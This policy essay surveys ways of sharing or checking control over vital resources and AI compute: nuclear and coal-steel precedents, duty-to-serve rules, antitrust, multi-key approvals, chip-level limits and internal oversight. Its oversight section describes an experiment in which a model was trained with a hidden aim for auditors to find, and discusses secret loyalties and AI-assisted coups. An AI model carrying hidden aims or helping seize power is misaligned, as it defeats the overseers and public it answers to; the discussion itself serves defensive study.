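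In August 1945, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko as saying, forty years later, that he was certain Stalin would not have given up making one. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore doubt that clearer thinking or better drafting would have saved the talks on the plan. They seem right about Stalin's Soviet Union, but one failed negotiation can't show that joint control never works.

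Weaker versions of the idea took effect. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites but does not run countries' enrichment plants. Since 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and Germany have jointly supervised the enrichment company Urenco. Major decisions need the agreement of all three governments, which makes it hard for any one of them to use the plants to make weapons material. But joint control of the plants did not stop Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, from taking centrifuge designs home to Pakistan in the 1970s, and Pakistan used them in its weapons programme.

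### Sharing coal and steel

In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing French and German coal and steel under a joint authority. He wanted to make war between the two countries "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible", since neither could fight a long war without coal and steel. The wartime Allies already controlled how much coal Germany's Ruhr region exported. Schuman offered Germany better terms, because French mines and steelworks would have to follow the same rules.

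France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg launched the European Coal and Steel Community in 1952. Companies kept their mines and steelworks, but a nine-member High Authority could fine them, ban discriminatory prices and block mergers. Its members were not allowed to take instructions from their governments. The Community could share out supplies among its members in a serious shortage. A court heard appeals, and a parliamentary assembly could dismiss the whole High Authority.

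The European Coal and Steel Community lasted for fifty years, but it was weaker in practice than on paper. When unsold coal piled up in 1959, its High Authority asked for emergency powers over production, but the national ministers refused. The historian John Gillingham argues that the Community also failed to break up the Ruhr's coal cartels.

The members of the European Coal and Steel Community have never fought one another, but there are good explanations besides their shared control of coal and steel. American troops stayed in Germany, all six countries belonged to NATO or soon joined it, and they all feared the Soviet Union. West Germany also remained at peace with Denmark, which did not join the Community until 1973. Oil was replacing coal by then, so a government that wanted a war would have cared less about who controlled the mines.

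The case is therefore weak evidence that sharing a flow prevents war. It is better evidence that countries will accept joint control of a vital industry if they already have a common ally and none of them has to disarm first. The United States and China are much further apart than France and West Germany were in 1950.

### Shared AI projects

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a 2024 proposal by Emery-Xu and colleagues that explicitly revives the Acheson–Lilienthal idea for AI. Others have called for an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, an idea the UN Secretary-General backed in 2023. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes that nuclear energy depends on specific materials that only some places have, and that international organisations are often badly suited to dealing with private companies, which do most of the leading work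 on AI.

The satellite organisation Intelsat shows how members of a shared project can divide control. When it began in 1964, the United States had 61% of the votes and Western Europe 30.5%. Important decisions normally needed the largest member's share plus another 12.5 points, or 73.5% in total. If a decision needs a fraction q of the votes, a member or group with share s can block it when:

s > 1 − q

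At Intelsat, a 26.5% share was enough to block a decision, so either the United States or a united Western Europe could stop one, but neither could make one alone. A shared AI project could use the same rule for decisions to train a more powerful model or allow a military use.

Votes matter less if the host country can take the machines. The atomic plan relied on the fact that anyone who seized a plant would need a year or more to turn it into an arsenal. A country that seized a data centre could give the chips new instructions the same day. Spreading data centres among members would also create more places to steal the model from, because each centre would need a copy to run it. A shared project would therefore need some technical way to stop a host from using the machines on its own.

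### The duty to serve

English common law long required innkeepers and ferrymen to serve any traveller who could pay. Such a duty limits an owner's right to refuse customers without changing who owns the asset. It suits infrastructure that would be wasteful to duplicate, such as a bridge or a power line.

In the 1870s nine firms controlled Chicago's grain elevators, which stored much of the grain going east, and set their prices together. In *Munn v. Illinois*, the US Supreme Court let the state cap those prices. An 1887 law required railroads to charge reasonable rates and not to favour particular customers. In 1906 Congress extended such duties to oil pipelines. It also barred railroads from carrying most goods that they produced themselves, which removed a reason for them to put their own goods ahead of a customer's.

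Electricity companies usually accept a duty to serve everyone in their area in return for a local monopoly. A regulator sets the revenue they may collect:

revenue = operating costs + allowed return × capital invested

A regulated company with $2 billion in annual costs and $10 billion invested at an allowed return of 9% can collect $2.9 billion a year. It can earn more by investing more, so it has a reason to build too much. Regulated companies may also win over the people who supervise them. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the new railroad commission, because it could be "of great use to the railroads".

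The regulator may also spend years settling disputes over access. In 1996 Congress required local telephone companies to connect competitors to their networks. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* describes how this changed the American telecommunications regulator's role from supervising monopolies to settling disputes between companies, for example over whether connection fees were fair. Financial and technological forces still favoured the large firms.

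### What it would mean for compute

A cloud company with a duty to serve might have to publish its terms, charge similar customers similar prices, and give notice and reasons before cutting anyone off. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* that control over infrastructure will determine whether a few large companies or many entrepreneurs build future AI applications. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), adapted from Wheeler's address to a European Parliament event, discusses how the EU's rules for internet providers might apply to AI. Those rules require providers to treat traffic equally, with some exceptions.

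Chips are harder to share than internet traffic, because one customer's training run can occupy them for months. A cloud company that also develops AI could reserve the best chips for itself and truthfully tell everyone else that none are left. A duty to serve compute customers would therefore need to come with a limit on the company's own use of its chips, or with a separation between its cloud business and its AI laboratory like the one Congress required of railroads.

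Governments may also impose conflicting duties on the same company. In 2020 China approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. American export controls later stopped Nvidia from selling those customers its best chips, so it could not fully meet their demand without breaking American law. In September 2025 China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's antitrust law.

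Refusing service is sometimes the safe choice. In 2005 a train derailed in Graniteville, South Carolina, and released chlorine gas, and nine people died. Four years later the railroad Union Pacific asked whether it could decline to carry chlorine over long distances when customers had closer suppliers. The federal rail regulator said it had to quote a price for the shipments. Water companies and factories need chlorine, and the regulator did not want railroads to decide which customers could have it.

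AI could cause far more harm than a chlorine leak, and that makes a general safety exception hard to write. Suppose a service is worth V to a customer, and there is a probability p that the customer will use it to do harm D. A provider that compares only these amounts should refuse when:

p × D > V

If the service is worth $10,000 and the harm would cost $10 billion, the provider should refuse whenever the probability of harm is above one in a million. Hardly any provider could show that a new customer's risk was lower than that, so providers could justify turning away almost anyone, including a competitor or a critic.

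A narrower exception would let the provider refuse particular requests, such as help with making a pathogen, but require specific evidence before it cut off the customer altogether. An independent body could review the decision quickly while the dangerous service stayed suspended. This works best for companies that can see what the customer is asking a model to do. An electricity company can see only how much power a data centre uses, so it has much less grounds to judge its customers.

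A duty to serve does little to restrict the holder's own projects, so a company could treat every customer fairly and still use its remaining chips to plan a coup.

### Breaking up and blocking

Antitrust law lets governments block mergers, ban agreements between rivals and sometimes break up monopolies. In 1904 the US Supreme Court ordered the breakup of Northern Securities, a company that combined two rival railroads in the north-west. Those railroads merged in 1970 with official approval. AT&T's breakup in 1984 created seven regional telephone companies, and one of them bought AT&T in 2005. Antitrust can disperse control for decades, but governments have to keep enforcing it.

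Several writers now compare AI companies to railroads. Zuckerman, in *AI's railroad to corruption*, cites an estimate that American spending on AI data centres from 2025 to 2032 will reach $10.3 trillion, or 3.63% of national output a year. The equivalent figure for railroads between 1870 and 1890 was 2.24%. He fears that AI will concentrate wealth in a few hands and that the owners of AI companies will use that wealth to influence politicians, as railroad owners did.

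The railroads also consolidated after investors lost money on them. According to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, this followed a financial panic in 1873, and by the early 1900s seven groups controlled two-thirds of the track. Wheeler (2026), who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a similar crash in AI could let the dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

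The largest cloud companies can partly fund data centres from their other businesses, while many smaller owners have borrowed to buy chips. If the five largest owners bought a third of everyone else's compute in a crash, their combined share would rise from 71% to about 81%. Their contribution to the concentration index, counting them as one firm, would rise from 5,041 points to about 6,500.

A crash could instead spread compute more widely if universities and start-ups bought chips cheaply. Princeton CITP accepts that freely downloadable models could also support new inventions after a bust, but concludes that the conditions that spread the benefits of earlier booms are missing. Chips also lose value much faster than railway track, so newcomers would have less time to profit from buying them at low prices.

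In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer urges governments to prepare to refuse to bail out AI companies. Refusing would make owners bear the losses from their own bad investments. But without strict merger control, it could leave the strongest companies as the only buyers of those that fail.

The proposed $85 billion merger of Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern, which would create the first coast-to-coast railroad company, is now testing American merger control. Baratta (2026), in *Regulators Finally Poised to Review America's Biggest Rail Merger*, reports that workers, customers and competitors oppose it. The Open Markets Institute has again urged regulators to reject the merger, warning that it would raise costs and give the combined company extraordinary power over freight.

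The ordinary concentration index is a poor guide to this railroad merger. One company runs mainly in the west and the other in the east, so on most routes at least one of them has no market share, and the index hardly changes. Yet the new company could decide whose freight crosses the country without changing railroads. The index would be a poor guide for the same reason if a chip designer bought a cloud company.

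AI companies can also tie themselves together without merging. A cloud company may invest in an AI developer that then spends much of the money on the investor's cloud. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* argues that such deals bind developers to the firms they might otherwise displace, and that regulators should make companies unwind them. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, a US antitrust agency, examined these arrangements in a January 2025 report.

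*AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) argues against intervening. The industry is highly innovative despite having few companies, and the hope of monopoly profits may be part of the reason. Breaking up the winners could therefore lead to higher prices and worse products in the long run. This is a reasonable argument about consumers, but it does less to answer concern about a coup, since faster innovation would also give a would-be dictator better tools.

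Antitrust cases are also slow. The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and the judge decided on remedies in September 2025 without ordering a breakup. Wheeler and Baer (2025), in *Google Decision Demonstrates Need to Overhaul Competition Policy for AI Era*, took this as evidence that Congress needs to write new rules. The world's AI compute would grow about 350-fold during a case of that length if it kept growing at the recent rate of 3.3-fold a year, so the market could change too much for the court's remedy to still apply.

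Strict antitrust enforcement may also discourage cooperation on safety. If two laboratories agreed to delay a dangerous model, a customer or prosecutor could accuse them of restricting supply. According to the Mercatus Center (2026), American agencies had withdrawn their guidelines on collaboration between competitors and asked the public in February whether to write new ones. A clear exception for safety agreements would help, provided officials could check that companies weren't using it to fix prices.

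### Requiring several keys

The owner of a dangerous system can be required to get someone else's approval before using it. From 1959 to 1963, Britain had 60 American Thor missiles that could deliver a nuclear explosion only if a British officer and an American officer each turned a key.

American missile crews also work in pairs, but they cannot veto the president's order. The crew checks that the order is authentic, and nobody besides the president has to agree that it is wise. Requiring more people to turn keys gives little protection against a leader if they must all obey that leader.

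Requiring more approvals makes misuse harder but also makes it easier to block a necessary action. Suppose each keyholder has a 5% chance of approving misuse, and a 10% chance of being unreachable or wrongly refusing when the action is justified. If everyone decides independently:

| Approvals needed | Chance that misuse goes ahead | Chance of blocking a justified use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
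| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | almost 0 | 41% |

Requiring approval from three of five keyholders protects better against both misuse and the withholding of access than relying on one keyholder. Requiring all five to approve almost eliminates misuse but lets any one of them withhold access.

### Chips that enforce agreed limits

Engineers could build such approvals into AI chips, and researchers have proposed several designs:

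- **Location checks.** A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away.
- **Limits on connections.** The chip exchanges data quickly with only a fixed group of others, so a buyer can't easily combine thousands of them to train a leading model.
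- **Expiring licences.** The chip does a set amount of work and then slows or stops unless it receives a new code from whoever issues licences. The code could require signatures from several governments.

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips. Two months later, Chinese officials summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in a chip it was selling to China. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, responded in August that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He argued that a built-in way to disable chips would give hackers and hostile governments a single weakness to exploit and could damage trust in American technology.

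Nvidia had a commercial reason to object, since Chinese customers would avoid chips that the American government could turn off. The objection is still sound, because a company that can disable chips it has sold has the same power as the inverter makers that can switch off European solar panels, but over machines that may soon run hospitals and ministries.

Reber's example was the Clipper chip, an American design from 1993 that would have encrypted phone calls while letting the police listen with a court order. Two government agencies would each have held half of every chip's key, so neither could listen alone. Dividing the keys was sensible, but in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw in the chip itself that let users block police access by trying tens of thousands of possible codes.

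The danger depends on the design. A location check shows where a chip is but doesn't let anyone stop it. A permanent limit on a chip's connections doesn't give anyone a way to disable the chip later. An expiring licence does, because the chip stops working if the issuer doesn't renew the licence.

Like a stockpile, a one-year licence gives a country that loses access up to a year to negotiate or find other chips, but it also lets someone who misuses the chips continue for up to a year. A weekly licence allows a much faster response to misuse but gives the issuer much more leverage over honest users. Even under Vitalik Buterin's all-or-nothing approvals, the issuers could threaten to cut everybody off at once.

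None of these designs affects the millions of chips that customers already own, and an owner with enough skill might remove the controls from a new one. Location checks and permanent limits would be a reasonable first step because they create little new power to withhold computing. Expiring licences would make more sense for a shared international project, where the host might otherwise seize the machines. The other members could hold some of the keys.

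### Oversight inside the holder

Outsiders may learn about a dangerous project too late, so some safeguards have to work inside the company or government. Forethought recommends that AI developers write rules against helping with coups into both the description of how a model should behave and the contract with any government that uses it. Models that do AI research should also refuse to help anyone get around security or insert a secret loyalty into a model.

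Forethought wants independent teams to try to make the models break the rules, and auditors to examine the models, their training data and their training code. Security should stop even senior executives from secretly changing a model or using a version without safeguards. Companies should also disclose how they use their compute, which would make it harder to hide a large project.

In an experiment that Anthropic published in March 2025, researchers trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams of auditors to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. This suggests that auditors need deep access to a model. The result is less encouraging about detecting secret loyalties that a company builds in deliberately, because the company would be hiding them from the auditors and could control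 what the auditors saw.

Forethought also recommends that companies share their strongest systems with several independent groups, so that leaders cannot plan with a tool nobody else has. A legislature, a court or a rival laboratory might then use an equally capable model to look for evidence of a plot. But wider access gives thieves more opportunities to steal the systems. Sharing access through the company's own servers reduces that risk, but lets the company cut off the groups' access.

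Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. If a coup needed 3,000 armed robots and no commander could direct more than 1,000, at least three commanders would have to take part. The limit is useless if a president can direct all three commanders' robots at once, so the robots would also have to refuse orders that a court or legislature had not authorised. Waiting for this authorisation could be dangerous in a war, when an army may have only minutes to respond.

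Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards before seizing power. But it argues that some, such as technical limits enforced by a supplier, can't be removed by one person acting alone, and that leaders may never seriously consider a coup if no easy opportunity appears.

Overseers whom a leader can dismiss need a quick way to be reinstated, or they may be absent when they are most needed. In the US, inspectors general investigate waste and abuse inside government departments, and the law requires the president to give Congress notice and reasons before removing one. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without doing so. A judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate them.

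### The law so far

No major jurisdiction has a law designed mainly to stop someone from using AI to seize power. The United States required developers to report very large training runs to the government, but President Trump revoked the order behind that requirement in January 2025. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents, and tell the state about their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally. The law also protects employees who report such dangers, which makes a dangerous project harder to keep secret.

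Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee say American merger control has become more permissive. *Paving the way for job losses* (MacFarlane, 2026) describes their finding that companies announced 30 mergers worth more than $10 billion each in 2025, more than in any of the previous three years. This is only partial evidence of weak enforcement, because the number of large deals also depends on share prices and interest rates. Presidents also have broad emergency powers, including under a 1934 law that lets them take control of communications networks or close them in wartime.

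The European Union has stronger protections for customers. Its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes it easier to switch between cloud companies and bans most switching charges from January 2027. This helps customers switch faster, though they still need to find another company with spare chips. The Digital Markets Act limits how the largest online platforms can favour their own services, and in November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether to apply it to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services.

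Europe's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess major risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The accompanying code of practice lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation among these risks, but doesn't specifically mention a seizure of power by a developer. The act also exempts AI that governments use only for military or national security purposes, where a coup would be easiest to stage.

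China's government can see and direct much of what its companies do. State-owned companies run the electricity grid, and developers must register many chatbots with the authorities before offering them to the public. These controls can stop a company from becoming a rival to the state, but they don't prevent the Communist Party's leaders from misusing the same systems, and no independent court or legislature can overrule those leaders. In July 2025, China also proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, with headquarters in Shanghai.

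### Matching the arrangement to the flow and the holder

| Flow | Most suitable arrangement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas | Shared emergency reserves | Poor countries have little stored and cannot outbid rich ones |
| Electricity | Duty to serve, with local control of equipment | A government can order the operator to cut the supply |
| Satellite connections | Duty to give notice before any new restriction | Foreign users may have no court to turn to |
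| Rare earths | Trade agreements, backed by stockpiles | The supplying government can break the agreement |
| Enriched uranium | Joint supervision and inspection | Someone can steal the designs, and some countries stay outside |
| Compute for customers | Duty to serve, with refusals for specific dangerous requests | Providers may use safety as an excuse |
| Compute for the holder's own use | Several keys for dangerous uses, with deep audits | Keyholders and auditors may all answer to one government |

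A founder with most of a company's votes can ignore its shareholders, so internal oversight works only if outsiders can enforce it. Regulators could require an independent auditor the founder cannot fire. A duty to serve would have helped Ukraine in 2022 if it had required SpaceX to give notice before restricting coverage and an American court had been willing to enforce it. Antitrust is less useful against someone who built a dominant company without buying rivals.

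For an ordinary company with an independent board, the greater weakness is that a government can order it to act against its own customers. Splitting up the company does little to prevent such orders, but customers are safer if some of their suppliers are in other countries.

In a democracy, the best protection against misuse by a head of state is to give some of the keys to people they cannot appoint or dismiss. Courts, legislatures and regional governments are the obvious candidates. They would need their own technical staff and access to strong AI models, since a judge can't give meaningful approval without knowing what a military system will do.

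Most of these safeguards are unavailable inside an autocracy, because the ruler can dismiss the judges and auditors. Foreign governments can still refuse to supply chips or the machines that make them. But chips the ruler already has will keep working for years, so refusing supply is much more effective before the ruler has a large stock of them.
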